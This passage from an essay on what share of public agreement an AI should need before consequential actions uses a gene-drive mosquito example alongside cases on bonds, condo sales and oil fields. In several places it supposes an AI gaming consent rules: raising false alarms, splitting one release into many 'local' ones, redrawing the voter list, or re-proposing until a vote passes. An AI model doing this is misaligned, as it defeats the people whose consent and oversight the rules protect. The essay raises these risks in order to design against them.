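One threshold can't suit every decision. Requiring 90% agreement for everything would long delay even a better bus timetable, while requiring only 60% would let the AI permanently change a wild species even if 40% of people objected. Buchanan and Tullock expected different thresholds for different kinds of decisions. Yudkowsky proposed something similar for coherent extrapolated volition, where the consensus the AI needs depends on how much its action would narrow the range of possible futures.

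Preventing one particular disaster should take little consensus because it rules out few possible futures and leaves people free to choose among the rest, while steering humanity into one particular future should take a great deal because it rules out nearly all the others. Yudkowsky thought the AI should be "conservative about saying 'yes,' and listen carefully for 'no.'" He wanted opposition to count for more than support, which is partly why he thought a strong preference of 10% of humanity might cancel a weak preference of 60%.

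In his example, an AI predicts with 80% probability that people's distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive could understand. That is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that already exist.

Releasing the mosquito is harder to classify, because a parent would say it prevents a disease, while a fisher would say it forces one future on the wetlands. Waiting leaves more options open for everyone who survives the delay, so by that measure the release needs more consensus.

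Later in the same paper, Yudkowsky demoted these rules because they could make the programmers' starting design too hard to change. He didn't want the design to "require unrealistic unanimity" before people could adopt better rules. He moved the sliding requirement, for which he never gave numbers, to a list of features that people might later choose for a society they would like to live in.

### When larger losses call for a higher threshold

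In the square-root example, the best threshold is 1 − √(c/S), where c is the difficulty of reaching agreement. With c fixed at 1, the threshold rises with S as follows.

| Loss to the outvoted (S) | Best threshold | Total cost at that threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 80% | 10 |
| 100 | 90% | 20 |
| 10,000 | 99% | 200 |

The share of people whom the group can overrule falls by a factor of ten only when the loss grows a hundredfold. The last column shows that the total cost keeps rising even when the group always picks the best threshold. If leaving a matter alone would cost each person 15, a collective decision is worthwhile when S is 25 but not when it is 100. Some high-stakes matters are therefore best kept off the AI's agenda.

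The table assumes that delay does the same harm however much is at stake. If S rises from 25 to 10,000 and delay also becomes 400 times as harmful, so that c rises from 1 to 400, the best threshold is still 80%. Malaria is a case like this, because the same facts that make a bad release terrible for the fishers can make a long wait terrible for the parents. Higher stakes justify a higher threshold only when the harm from acting wrongly grows by a larger factor than the harm from waiting.

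### How many votes it takes to be sure

So far, we have treated a vote mostly as a record of what a person wants. It can also be evidence about a fact, such as whether the new mosquito is safe.

Suppose everyone wants the release if it will turn out well and opposes it if it will turn out badly. Both outcomes are equally likely at the start, and each voter independently judges correctly with probability p, which is above one half. If Y people vote yes and N vote no, the odds that the release will turn out well are

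$$\frac{p^{Y}(1-p)^{N}}{(1-p)^{Y}p^{N}} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{Y-N}.$$

Only the lead of yes votes over no votes affects the odds. If acting wrongly costs R times as much as wrongly doing nothing, the AI should act when the odds exceed R, which means

$$Y-N > \frac{\ln R}{\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)} .$$

For p = 0.6 and R = 1,000, the right-hand side is about 17.04, so the yes votes must lead by 18. The next table applies this to groups of different sizes, with the lead rounded up to an even number because each group has an even number of voters.

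| Cost of acting wrongly (R) | Lead needed | Share of 100 people | Share of 1,000 | Share of 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 53% | 50.3% | 50.0003% |
| 1,000 | 18 | 59% | 50.9% | 50.0009% |
| 1 million | 36 | 68% | 51.8% | 50.0018% |

General distrust of the AI's plans barely raises the required lead. If people start out believing that only one such plan in a hundred turns out well, the lead has to grow by about 11 votes. In a vote of all humanity, a lead of 30 people would then be enough to justify an action that is a thousand times worse than inaction if it goes wrong. The risk that voters will make independent mistakes therefore can't justify requiring a high percentage in a large group.

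Nobody should trust a lead of 30 people out of eight billion, because real voters share their mistakes. Most people would learn about the mosquito from a few field trials and news stories. Suppose the world consists of 20 equal blocs, each believing a different source that is right 60% of the time. If R is 1,000, the AI now needs a lead of 18 blocs, which means 19 against one, or 95% of the people. With 18 blocs it needs unanimity, and with 17 even a unanimous vote falls short, because it gives odds of only about 985 to 1.

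A high percentage makes sense when many votes depend on few independent sources. When there are too few, counting more people won't supply the better evidence the group needs. The extreme case is an AI that explains its own proposal to everybody. If everyone believes the explanation and it is wrong one time in 50, the odds that it is right can't exceed 49 to 1, even if all eight billion people vote yes. The AI's designers would do more for safety by funding separate field trials than by raising the threshold from 90% to 95%.

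Losses to the people outvoted can also justify a high percentage. The fishers may lose the wetlands even if the release ends malaria as promised and every voter judged it correctly. If each opponent loses nine times what each supporter gains, the intensity formula gives a threshold of 90%, whether the group has 100 members or eight billion.

### How unanimity can convict the innocent

Demanding more agreement can even make a wrong action more likely, as *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) showed for juries. Courts that require unanimity do so largely to protect innocent defendants. But a juror who thinks strategically has the same reason as the health officer with the bad trial result to doubt her own impression.

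Suppose each member of a 12-person jury forms the right impression 80% of the time, half of all defendants are guilty, and convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one. In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model, a juror who thinks the defendant is innocent still votes to convict about 58% of the time under unanimity. The lead formula instead requires a lead of two votes, or seven out of 12, and under that rule jurors do best by voting for what they believe.

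| Votes needed to convict | Chance of convicting an innocent defendant | Chance of acquitting a guilty one |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 12 | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| 12 of 12 | 0.7% | 65% |

In the model, as the jury grows, the chance of convicting an innocent defendant rises towards 0.8% if conviction requires a unanimous vote. If it requires any fixed percentage of votes below unanimity, the chances of convicting an innocent defendant and of acquitting a guilty one both shrink towards zero.

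The model leaves out the discussion real jurors have before they vote. If all 12 want the right verdict, they can compare impressions and then vote together, and the voting rule hardly matters. Parents and fishers have more reason to slant what they tell one another, so discussion would help them less. An ordinary person in a vote of billions also probably doesn't think about the one case in which their vote is decisive. An AI agent voting for that person could easily do so, and then some yes votes would be cast for people whose own information pointed to no.

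### Actions that people can undo

Reversibility lowers the threshold mainly by limiting the loss. Suppose the people outvoted would lose 100 a year from a bad release. If the damage lasts for a century, S is 10,000 and the cost example gives a threshold of 99%. If people can end the release after one year, S is 100 and the threshold is 90%. An AI that can't get 99% agreement for a permanent release might therefore do better to propose a temporary one. A temporary release would also produce evidence about the wetlands that doesn't depend on forecasts.

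But an action is reversible only if people can get it reversed. If ending the yearly releases takes 90% agreement, a company that sells the mosquitoes needs to win over only a little more than 10% of voters to keep them going. Yudkowsky's preference for "no" over "yes" suggests that stopping should take less agreement than starting. In the strictest version, the AI would recount support every year and stop the releases if it had fallen below the threshold for starting them.

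Stopping can also become a high-stakes action. People in malarial areas build up partial immunity through repeated infection and lose it when the infections stop. If the AI protected a region for ten years and then abruptly quit because support had slipped from 90% to 89%, the disease could come back worse than before.

A safer rule would treat a pause differently from a permanent end. A minority large enough to have blocked the releases at the start could make the AI pause any expansion for a few months while auditors investigate the minority's complaint. Ending the releases for good could require a simple majority and a plan for protecting people afterwards. The minority should not be able to force repeated pauses with the same complaint, because they would add up to a veto.

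Words like "stop" and "start" are also easy to manipulate, because almost any plan can be described as an attempt to stop something, such as malaria, ageing or traffic. It's better to compare the choices people would still have a year later if the AI acted with those they would have if it didn't.

### Emergencies

Suppose a new strain of malaria resists the usual drugs and deaths rise sharply. Delay then does more harm, which is a reason to lower the threshold. In the cost example, if S is 100 and the cost of delay goes from 1 to 16, the best threshold falls from 90% to 60%. But people in a hurry have little time to check what the AI tells them, so they are also more likely to share the same mistake, which is a reason to raise the threshold.

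A yes given in an emergency may also be weaker evidence of support. Farzulla points out that a count of yes and no answers doesn't distinguish enthusiastic support from reluctant acceptance, or from agreement given only because every option was unacceptable. A parent who has to choose between an untested mosquito and an epidemic may well agree for that last reason.

People can avoid part of this conflict by agreeing on emergency measures before they need them, though only for emergencies that somebody foresees. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that an assembly convened in advance could set the limits within which officials may act quickly. Assemblies could also judge afterwards whether institutions had acted legitimately. In a quiet year, 90% of the region might agree that the AI may hand out medicine and release short-lived mosquitoes whenever deaths pass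 a certain number, but may never use an emergency to release the permanent kind. The AI could then act within hours and still have the consent of 90%.

For the rest, the threshold could start low and rise. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed in 2004 that a government's emergency powers should lapse after two months unless 60% of the legislature renewed them, with 70% required two months later and 80% for every renewal after that. Under a milder rule in South Africa's constitution, a majority of the National Assembly can extend a state of emergency once, and any later extension requires 60%. In both cases, the threshold is lowest when delay would do the most harm, and it rises as people get time to check the facts.

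A threshold that rises over time does not protect against an action that is complete on its first day. If 51% can approve the permanent mosquito during an emergency, requiring 80% to renew the approval later won't undo it. Emergency powers should therefore cover only measures that people can end. There may be emergencies in which only an irreversible action would save lives, and this rule would sacrifice those lives to prevent irreversible actions based on false alarms. Whether that is worth it depends on how often false alarms would happen, and an AI that wanted its proposals to pass would have a reason to raise false alarms.

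### Who decides how high the stakes are

If a routine action requires 60% support and a grave one requires 90%, a proposal with 70% support passes or fails depending on how someone classifies it. People will then fight over the classification. Most bills in the US Senate need 60 votes to end debate, but certain budget bills need only a simple majority, so both parties try to fit other policies into budget bills. An official called the parliamentarian advises on which provisions qualify.

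An AI could do the same more skilfully. It might divide the release of the permanent mosquito into 100 district releases and call each one local, although the trait would spread from any one district to the rest.

Neither the supporters of a proposal nor its opponents can safely be left to decide whether it is routine or grave. If a simple majority decides, it can avoid the 90% threshold whenever it likes by calling the proposal routine. But if any group of more than 10% can declare a proposal grave, that group can then vote it down under the 90% rule, so it can block even routine proposals that should need only 60%.

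A separate panel would do better, particularly if its questions are factual, such as whether the action spreads without further help, how many people would suffer a serious loss, and how long the action would take to undo. The AI could supply forecasts, as long as the panel also got them from people and models that had no part in the proposal. When the panel can't agree, the higher threshold is usually safer, unless the delay could do as much harm as the action.

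The panel would also have to decide who is affected. Farzulla notes that a mistake here can lead to a mistake about consent, because his rule gives no weight to anyone outside the affected group. If the panel forgets a village downstream, it could get 95% agreement from everyone else without knowing whether the village accepts the release.

Weighting votes by stake, as Farzulla proposes, would give people another reason to distort the facts. He requires stakes to be on a common scale before anyone counts them, so he isn't relying on people's own claims. Exaggerated claims could change the result. Suppose the 900 townspeople each gain 1 from the release and the 100 fishers each lose 4. Supporters then hold 69% of the stakes, and the release passes a 60% threshold. If each fisher claims a loss of 9, the supporters' share falls to 50% and the release fails. If the townspeople respond by claiming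 to gain 3 each, their share rises to 75% and the release passes.

If the claimed stakes also set the threshold, voters have two reasons to exaggerate. A fisher who claims a larger loss gets a heavier vote and also moves the proposal from the 60% rule towards the 90% rule.

Even with honest figures, the designers shouldn't both weight votes by stake and raise the threshold to account for how much people stand to lose. In the example with true stakes, the townspeople gain 900 in total from the release and the fishers lose 400. A stake-weighted count with a 50% threshold already picks the option with the higher total. Raising that threshold to 90% because each fisher loses more than each townsperson gains counts the fishers' loss a second time. An unweighted vote with an 80% threshold, which the intensity formula gives here, counts it once. Farzulla would not object to a high weighted threshold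 on these grounds, because he wants to know who has authorised the action, which a higher total doesn't show.

### A tiered rule for the mosquito

A rule with a few levels would be easier to apply than a formula, because the panel wouldn't have to put a number on the stakes. For the mosquito, the rule might look like this.

| Action | Whose agreement counts | Needed to start | How it can end |
|---|---|---|---|
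| Give bed nets or medicine | Each person who receives them | That person's consent | Anyone can refuse at any time |
| Test short-lived mosquitoes in one district | People in and around the district | 60% | A majority can end the test |
| Release short-lived mosquitoes across the region every year | Everyone within their range | 80% | 20% can force a pause and an audit, and a majority can end the releases |
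| Release the permanent mosquito | Everyone it could eventually reach | 90%, in two counts a year apart | It can't |
| Kill some people to benefit the rest | Nobody's agreement is enough | Never | – |

The panel would remove plans that violate rights before anyone votes, and a cohesive minority could still use a proportional veto on what remains.

The percentages are judgements. In the cost example, with c at 1, they correspond to losses of about 6, 25 and 100 for the three collective actions. A permanent release could easily have an S of 10,000, which would make the best threshold 99%. But if the children who die during the delay raise c to 100, the best threshold is 90% again. Mistaken answers would also make a 99% rule hard to administer.

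Suppose 87% of the people affected want the permanent mosquito and 85% would accept yearly releases. The permanent mosquito fails because its threshold is higher, but the yearly releases pass, and the parents get most of the protection they wanted within months. After a few years, everyone can see what has happened to the fish. If the wetlands are healthy, some fishers may decide to support the permanent version. If the catch has collapsed, a majority can end the releases.

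This compromise has drawbacks. Yearly releases need continuing money and staff, and they may miss remote villages that a self-spreading trait would reach. Some children there will die because 13% of voters were enough to stop the permanent mosquito. The fishers also lose the vote on yearly releases and need help from other voters to end those releases.

Any rule with levels encourages an AI to design plans that fall just below a boundary. This is useful when the AI changes a plan to put less at risk, such as by making a mosquito die out sooner. But an AI could also divide one large plan into small ones without reducing the total at risk, so the panel should count related actions together. Thirty district tests in one region amount to a regional release and should need an 80% majority.

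The rule should be neither too easy nor too hard to change, so the designers could make the whole rule expire after ten years unless 80% vote to renew it. That gives everyone a reason to negotiate a better version, as long as the AI loses its authority to take collective actions if they fail to agree.

### The bar for superintelligence

The largest AI decision that people now propose to make conditional on public consent is whether to build superintelligence, AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Building it could change nearly everyone's life and might be impossible to undo, so any scale of thresholds that rises with the stakes should put this decision at the top. None of the main proposals so far specifies what percentage of the public must consent.

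The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The Statement doesn't specify what share of scientists or the public would have to agree. Strong buy-in might mean 60% or 95%, and the public might be one country's voters or everyone on Earth.

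Having two conditions makes sense because scientists would judge whether the technology is safe, and the public would decide whether to accept its effects on their lives. Members of the public mostly depend on the same few experts and companies for information about safety, so even eight billion votes would add little evidence about it. Scientists can share a mistake too, for example if they all rely on the same tests and an AI has learned to behave well in them. A 95% consensus among scientists who used ten independent methods would be much stronger evidence of safety than the same consensus based on one method.

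In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (September 2026), Landemore and Tang argue for a global citizens' assembly to help companies and governments slow down together. They compare the AI race to a stag hunt, in which everyone does best by cooperating but each hunter will chase a hare if they expect the others to give up. In their view, the racers need assurance that their rivals are holding back. Independent evaluators could check what the companies do, but a rival government has little reason to trust evaluators the companies chose. The assembly would be a witness that all sides find credible. That role depends on how much the sides trust the assembly, and a voting threshold alone can't create that trust.

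A month earlier, Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* had described a three-stage plan for public participation. AI companies would use their chatbots to consult hundreds of millions of people and produce a draft of what people want AI to do and never do. People would then discuss the draft with one another online. Finally, national assemblies and referendums would lead to a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace it. The plan doesn't set a voting share for any stage. It aims for something "most people in the world would find acceptable", and the result would have no legal force, much like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

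Landemore also cites an investigation by *The Economist*, which found that AI models' values are often more extreme than those of the average person in the countries surveyed. If such a model drafts the text, people could overwhelmingly approve it even though it leaves out what many of them care about. An assembly would help because its members can spend months on the question and rewrite the draft. Their conclusions would show roughly what other people might accept after the same amount of thought. But in Farzulla's terms, people outside the assembly would still not have authorised anything.

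In *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Before passing each limit, a company would have to show that its safeguards are good enough. These thresholds are levels of capability, and neither principle sets a share of people who must agree. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, writes that the post leaves society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. The post doesn't specify the first limit, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to one that didn't. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title as the post, calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

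That is a little harsh, since requiring a company to prove its safeguards before each step would be a real constraint if somebody enforced it. But OpenAI has left the question of consent open for years. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), it wrote that people around the world should democratically decide the bounds for AI systems, and that it didn't yet know how to design a mechanism for this.

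The default when a vote falls short of the threshold may matter more than the missing percentage. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls in which between 55% and 77% of US adults said that AI is moving too fast or should slow down. The polls didn't ask whether anyone should ever build superintelligence, and some of these people might accept it later with better safeguards. But suppose they all opposed building it now. If companies needed 90% agreement to go ahead, even 55% opposition would be far more than enough to stop them. But 77% would be too few if the public needed 90% agreement to stop the companies.

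## What happened where a supermajority replaced unanimity?

No AI has ever needed the agreement of 90% of humanity, so the evidence about such rules comes from smaller groups. Investors who lent to struggling governments, owners of ageing apartment blocks and companies drilling into the same oil field have all faced unanimity rules, which let a few members block a deal that most of the group wanted. Many of them now decide by thresholds between 50% and 90%, with some protection for those outvoted. Economists have also compared the rules directly in laboratory bargaining experiments with small groups.

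### Creditors who refuse a deal

A government borrows by selling bonds to thousands of investors. If it can't repay them in full, it may offer to swap the old bonds for new ones that pay less. Most investors may prefer the swap to a default, but each would do better still if everyone else took the loss. If changing the payment terms requires every holder's consent, an investor who refuses the swap keeps the original claim and can sue for it.

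Argentina offered its creditors a bond swap in 2005, and 76% took part. Fang, Schumacher and Trebesch report in *Restructuring Sovereign Bonds* that the other 24% held out with about $20 billion of bonds, equal to 10% of the country's annual output. After ten years they were repaid in full, which was more than the creditors who accepted the swap received.

A *collective action clause* is a term in a bond contract that lets a large majority of investors accept a swap on behalf of everyone. *The International Architecture for Resolving Sovereign Debt Involving Private-Sector Creditors* (2020), a paper by the International Monetary Fund (IMF), describes how these clauses developed. They became common in bonds under New York law from 2003. At first, investors voted on each bond issue separately, so with a 75% threshold, an investor could block the swap of a $500 million issue by buying a little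 over $125 million of it. Newer clauses therefore let a government pool the votes from many issues.

| Way of counting | Needed across the whole pool | Needed in each issue |
|---|---|---|
| Issue by issue | – | 75% |
| Two-part count | two thirds | 50% |
| Single count | 75% | – |

Under the single count, investors must hold more than $5 billion of a $20 billion pool to block a swap. They lose their separate votes but are guaranteed equal treatment, because a government can use the single count only if it offers all of them the same new bond or the same choice of bonds.

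Argentina and Ecuador were the first to use the newer clauses, in 2020, and both chose the two-part count. In Ecuador, holders of about 98% of the debt accepted, and the clauses bound the rest. In Argentina, according to The Japan Times (2021), 93.5% accepted and the clauses raised participation to 99%, or to 100% for the bonds with the newest clauses. Measured at market prices, investors lost about 41% in Ecuador and 50% in Argentina.

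Restructurings also became faster. The IMF found that those completed between 2014 and 2020 took 1.2 years on average, compared with 3.5 years between 1978 and 2010. It also found that no private creditor sued after a restructuring in which the government had used the clauses.

The clauses directly added only the last few percent, but they probably also led more investors to accept voluntarily, since refusing is pointless for an investor who expects the others' votes to bind them anyway. Argentina's offer was also less harsh in 2020 than in 2005, and investors hold out less when they stand to lose less.

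Bank loans provide a closer comparison, because changing their payment terms still generally requires every lender's consent. In *A Stocktaking of the Current International Architecture for Resolving Sovereign Debt* (2025), the IMF reports very high participation in recent bond swaps and only one case of a holdout. By July 2025, Ghana, Sri Lanka, Suriname and Zambia had restructured nearly all their international bonds but had not finished restructuring their commercial loans. The same governments were dealing with both kinds of lender in the same years, so the voting rule is a plausible reason for the difference. Another is that some loans are secured on assets, which gives the lender less reason to compromise.

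Bond prices suggest when people want a high threshold. The IMF cites research that bonds with the newer clauses trade at lower yields, meaning investors pay more for them. But as Ecuador approached its restructuring, investors paid more for its one bond without the newer clauses, whose restructuring was easier to block. Argentina's older bonds, with higher thresholds, also traded above its newer ones, although the two groups differed in other ways too. Buchanan and Tullock would predict roughly this pattern, in which people value a rule that makes agreement easier until they know whether they will want to hold out, and then value a veto.

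### Choosing the voters after the vote

Both governments reserved the right to decide, after seeing the votes, which bond issues to pool. To see why this worried investors, suppose a government has three bond issues.

| Issue | Size | Share that accepts |
|---|---|---|
| A | $50 billion | 90% |
| B | $30 billion | 60% |
| C | $20 billion | 10% |

Support across all three issues is 65%, just short of two thirds, and support within issue C is far below 50%. If the government drops C from the pool, support rises to 79% and the swap binds everyone who holds A or B. The government can then make a second, slightly better offer to all three groups and use the single count. If 95% of the investors in A and B accept, they hold about $76 billion of the $100 billion, so the offer also binds the investors in C, even if all of them refuse.

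Commentators called this second step the "Pac-Man" strategy, after the video game. Argentina warned investors that it might use the strategy in future, and *The Argentine Collective Action Clause Controversy* (Buchheit and Gulati, 2020) describes an outcry over the changes Argentina wanted. Investors in both countries then negotiated limits on these tactics in their new bonds. A government can now change the pool afterwards only if it gives investors five business days to withdraw their votes, or if more than two thirds of the original pool had approved the offer. In the example, support in the original pool was 65%, so the investors in A and B would get the chance to withdraw their votes.

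An AI could use the same trick with a map. If the fishing villages vote against releasing the mosquito, the AI could redraw the affected region to leave them out, or add three distant cities whose residents hardly care. A 90% threshold protects nobody if the AI can change the list of voters afterwards, so the designers should fix that list before the count.

Bondholders accept the supermajority clause when they buy the bond, which is also a good answer to Farzulla's complaint that a supermajority binds people who never authorised it. But changing a rule this way is slow. The IMF endorsed the newer clauses in 2014, and by mid-2025 they covered 79% of outstanding international government bonds, while the rest still had older terms.

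### Selling a building over some owners' objections

Singapore instead passed a law to replace its rule that every owner must agree to the sale of an entire apartment block. Land there is scarce, so a developer may offer to buy a whole block, demolish it and build a taller one. According to Stacked Homes' *How condo en bloc sales became a speculative exit strategy in Singapore*, the government announced in 1997 that it wanted to make such sales easier, to fit more homes on the land and avoid a build-up of decaying blocks. Since 1999, a collective sale has needed 90% agreement if the building is less than ten years old and 80% if it is older.

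Unlike the bondholders, people who already owned a flat in Singapore in 1999 had bought it when their neighbours couldn't force them to sell. Collective sales rise and fall with property prices, so comparing their number before and after 1999 would not isolate the effect of the new thresholds. Singapore's changes since then are more informative about what goes wrong under a supermajority rule.

One problem was how to measure 80%. After a public consultation, the Ministry of Law (2007) explained that a floor-area requirement would be added. Owners in favour now need enough of the building's floor area as well as enough of its "share value", a number assigned to each flat. Checking both measures is a modest version of Farzulla's proposal to check the result under every plausible set of weights.

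Repeated attempts were another problem, because opponents have to defeat every attempt to prevent a sale. A proposal with a 10% chance of passing on each attempt has a 65% chance of passing at least once in ten independent attempts. Spacing attempts three years apart allows only four in a decade, which reduces the chance to 34%.

Singapore has made it harder to retry a failed collective sale. Under the rules described in *Amendments to en bloc sale legislation take effect from 15 July 2010* (2010), a failed sale triggered a two-year restriction, during which the first retry needed the approval of 50% of owners and later retries needed 80%. A government bill introduced in August 2026 would extend the restriction to three years. According to the Ministry of Law's *Proposed Amendments to the Collective Sale Regime* (2026), the bill would also require 35% support to begin a sale attempt and cut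 the time for collecting signatures from 12 months to six, partly to limit the pressure on owners who don't want to sell.

This lesson also applies to AI. A sales committee gets tired of knocking on doors, but an AI could reword the mosquito proposal slightly and put it to a vote every week until it happened to pass. Any threshold for an irreversible action therefore needs a limit on how often the AI may ask.

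### When one owner can still stop the sale

Owners who refuse to sell can object to the Strata Titles Board, a tribunal that has focused on mediation since 2010, and then to a court. The law allows only a few grounds for blocking a sale. One is a lack of good faith, which the court judges from the price, how the owners divide the money and the buyer's connections to any of them. In 2009 Singapore's Court of Appeal stopped the S$500 million sale of the Horizon Towers complex on this ground, partly because members of the sales committee had conflicts of interest.

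An owner in Singapore can also object that the sale would leave them with less than they paid for the flat, after certain deductions, or that the proceeds wouldn't cover their mortgage. This narrow individual right gives one owner who would lose money a way to stop a sale that 95% of the others want.

The right is very narrow. Suppose a woman bought her flat in 1985 for S$300,000 and would receive S$1.5 million for it. She has no financial loss, even if she can't afford another home nearby and has to leave neighbours of 40 years. The *Land Titles (Strata) (Amendment) Bill* (2026) adds that an owner has not lost money merely because others gain more. According to the property site 99.co, the proposals would raise the maximum a court can award objecting owners from 0.25% to 0.5% of the sale proceeds, which may cover the cost of moving but would hardly make up for losing neighbours.

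*Compensation thresholds for collective sales*, which compares Singapore with Australia, notes that three Australian states, like Singapore, let a large majority sell a building, and that the law sets a minimum payment for owners who refuse. A minimum payment suits property because it has a market price. But a fisher who inherited a boat and paid nothing for the wetlands would have no loss under Singapore's test.

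The 2026 bill would also lower the threshold to 70% for buildings between 40 and 59 years old and to 65% for older ones. Old buildings need expensive repairs, so refusing a sale costs the other owners more as the building ages. Lowering the threshold as inaction becomes more harmful is a practical answer to Rae's objection that unanimity ignores such harm. But a building's age is much harder to dispute than an AI's forecast of malaria deaths.

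### Pooling an oil field

Oil moves underground, and in the United States it belongs to whoever pumps it out. Companies with neighbouring leases therefore race to drain the same field. They drill too many wells and release the natural gas that pushes oil to the surface, which can leave much of the oil trapped. If they pool the field, one company runs it and they all share the profits. In the 1940s, the trade journal *Oil Weekly* estimated that early pooling could raise recovery from some fields two to five times.

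Pooling requires agreement on how to divide the profits. *The Influence of Private Contractual Failure on Regulation* (Libecap and Wiggins, 1985) compares three states with different rules. Texas required everyone to agree. In Oklahoma, once enough companies had agreed, regulators could force the rest to join. Wyoming is largely federal land, where a majority could pool a field and usually did so before anyone had found oil. The table gives the share of each state's oil output that came from fully pooled fields.

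| State | Agreement needed | 1948 | 1955 | 1965 | 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | everyone | 0% | 4% | 16% | 20% |
| Oklahoma | 85% from 1945, 63% from 1951 | 9% | 25% | 30% | 38% |
| Wyoming | a majority, on federal land | 58% | 55% | 70% | 82% |

Libecap and Wiggins estimated that Oklahoma's rules raised the share of output that was pooled by about 37 percentage points over Texas's on average, and by 14 points in 1975, after allowing for the fields' size and depletion. Of the 261 Oklahoma fields they checked, 134 had approval of between 67% and 99%, so a unanimity rule would have blocked those agreements as they stood. In the other 127, everyone agreed, perhaps because, as with the bonds, refusing would have achieved little.

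When oil companies in Texas couldn't get everyone to agree to pool a whole field, they often pooled parts of it instead. The Slaughter field ended up with 28 separate areas, and the companies drilled 427 extra wells, at a cost of about $156 million, to keep oil from crossing the boundaries between them. A similar barrier could not stop a self-spreading mosquito from reaching the next district.

The comparison between states is flawed because companies helped choose the rules. Small firms often did well without pooling, since regulators let them drill more wells per acre, and they opposed any law that could force them to join. Texas had more of these firms, which may explain both why it kept unanimity and why its companies found agreement difficult. *Land Tenure Patterns and Unitization* adds that patterns of land ownership help explain why the two states chose such different laws.

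### Agreeing before anyone knows where the oil is

Wyoming's lead over Oklahoma is probably due more to timing than to the difference between 63% and a simple majority. Before exploration, nobody knows which lease has the most oil, so companies can agree to share profits by acreage. Once they have drilled, each company knows more about its own lease than the others do. Negotiations over some older federal fields came after the early stage and broke down as they did in Texas and Oklahoma, even though federal law offered the same exemption from its acreage limits to companies that pooled.

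The oil case is some of the best practical evidence for Buchanan and Tullock's idea that people agree more easily before they know their own position. It may apply less to fisheries, because the oil was hidden at the start, while fishers already know how they make their living.

Holdouts are also hard to identify. In negotiations over the Prentice field in Texas, companies' estimates of how porous the rock was differed by 60 to 100%, which helped delay agreement for nine years. A company that demanded a larger share might have been bluffing, or its engineers might have believed that its lease was worth more. Under a 63% threshold, the other companies can overrule it in either case.

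Some refusals were probably justified. *Regulatory Remedies to the Common Pool* (Libecap and Smith, 2001) shows that when a field contains both oil and gas, there may be no pooling plan that makes every owner better off. The share of pooled output measures how often companies reached agreement, but not what the outvoted companies lost. Oklahoma's figures therefore show that a lower threshold reduced decision costs, but they provide little information about external costs.

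Dissenters on federal land had an unusual protection. A company that thought the operator was neglecting its lease could drill there itself. If it found enough oil, it could demand a share of the pooled profits and recover several times its drilling costs. An AI's designers could adapt this by paying for the fishers to run their own trial of the mosquito, with scientists the fishers choose, before any permanent release. The designers would also promise to reopen the decision if the trial showed serious harm.

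### Three people and £20

In laboratory experiments, the researcher assigns the voting rule, which avoids the problem of people choosing their own. Miller and Vanberg, in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, tested Buchanan and Tullock's claim that unanimity causes more delay. They put 48 Oxford students into groups of three and asked each group to divide £20. Each member proposed a division and voted on the others' proposals, and then a computer randomly picked which proposal would count. If that proposal failed, the money shrank by 10% and the group tried again. A proposal needed two of the three votes to pass for half the students, and all three for the rest. Everyone played 15 times with changing partners.

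Under majority rule, 87% of first proposals had enough votes to pass, compared with 70% under unanimity. But in the last ten games under majority rule, 78% of proposals gave one person nothing. Under unanimity, nearly every proposal gave each person at least 30%.

A failed first round destroys £2, so first-round failures cost each group an average of roughly 26p under majority rule and 60p under unanimity. Unanimity therefore costs each person about 11p more, but it removes a roughly one-in-four chance of being the one offered nothing. Someone who cared only about their average winnings would choose majority rule, but most people would probably pay 11p to avoid that risk.

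The result depends on how much groups lose by delaying. In *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* (2014), Miller and Vanberg compared groups of three and seven, using 101 students, and halved the money after each failed proposal. The next table shows the share of first proposals that received enough votes to pass.

| Rule | Groups of three | Groups of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 88% | 75% |
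| Unanimity | 74% | 67% |

In the groups of three, unanimity now cost about 47p more per person than majority rule in the first round, instead of 11p. If delay means that children die of malaria, requiring unanimity as insurance does much more harm.

Contrary to Buchanan and Tullock's expectation, the extra delay from unanimity did not grow with group size in this experiment. The gap was 14 points for groups of three and eight for groups of seven. The second experiment also found no general tendency for individuals to refuse low offers more readily when they have a veto, although the first had suggested one. In the groups of seven under unanimity, members accepted 91% of others' proposals.

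*Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* cites a theoretical result that majority rule can make groups agree too early when waiting would increase what they have to share. Suppose three people can divide £24 today or £30 tomorrow, and each expects £10 on average if they wait. Under majority rule, today's proposer can give one person £10, keep £14 and leave the third with nothing, so the group settles for £24. Under unanimity, the proposer would have to give each of the others £10 and keep only £4, so the group waits for the £30. A high threshold could similarly make an AI wait for a safer mosquito, if one is really being developed.

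### What talking changes

Miller and Vanberg's students could not talk to each other. In *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, Goeree and Yariv (2011) had groups vote with and without prior discussion, under simple majority, a two-thirds majority and unanimity. Members' interests were the same in some groups and conflicted in others. Without discussion, the three rules produced significantly different outcomes, largely as the theory of jury voting predicts. These differences were considerably smaller when groups could talk first, and groups then made better decisions under every rule.

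This suggests that designers may gain more from helping people discuss a proposal than from fine-tuning the threshold. But the differences between rules return when communication carries a penalty. In *Legislative bargaining with costly communication*, each second of talk increased the chance that the game would end before anyone could make a proposal, and groups under unanimity still talked longer. A discussion among billions also differs from one in a laboratory, because most people can't question the person whose evidence they are relying on.

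### What bondholders have that fishers lack

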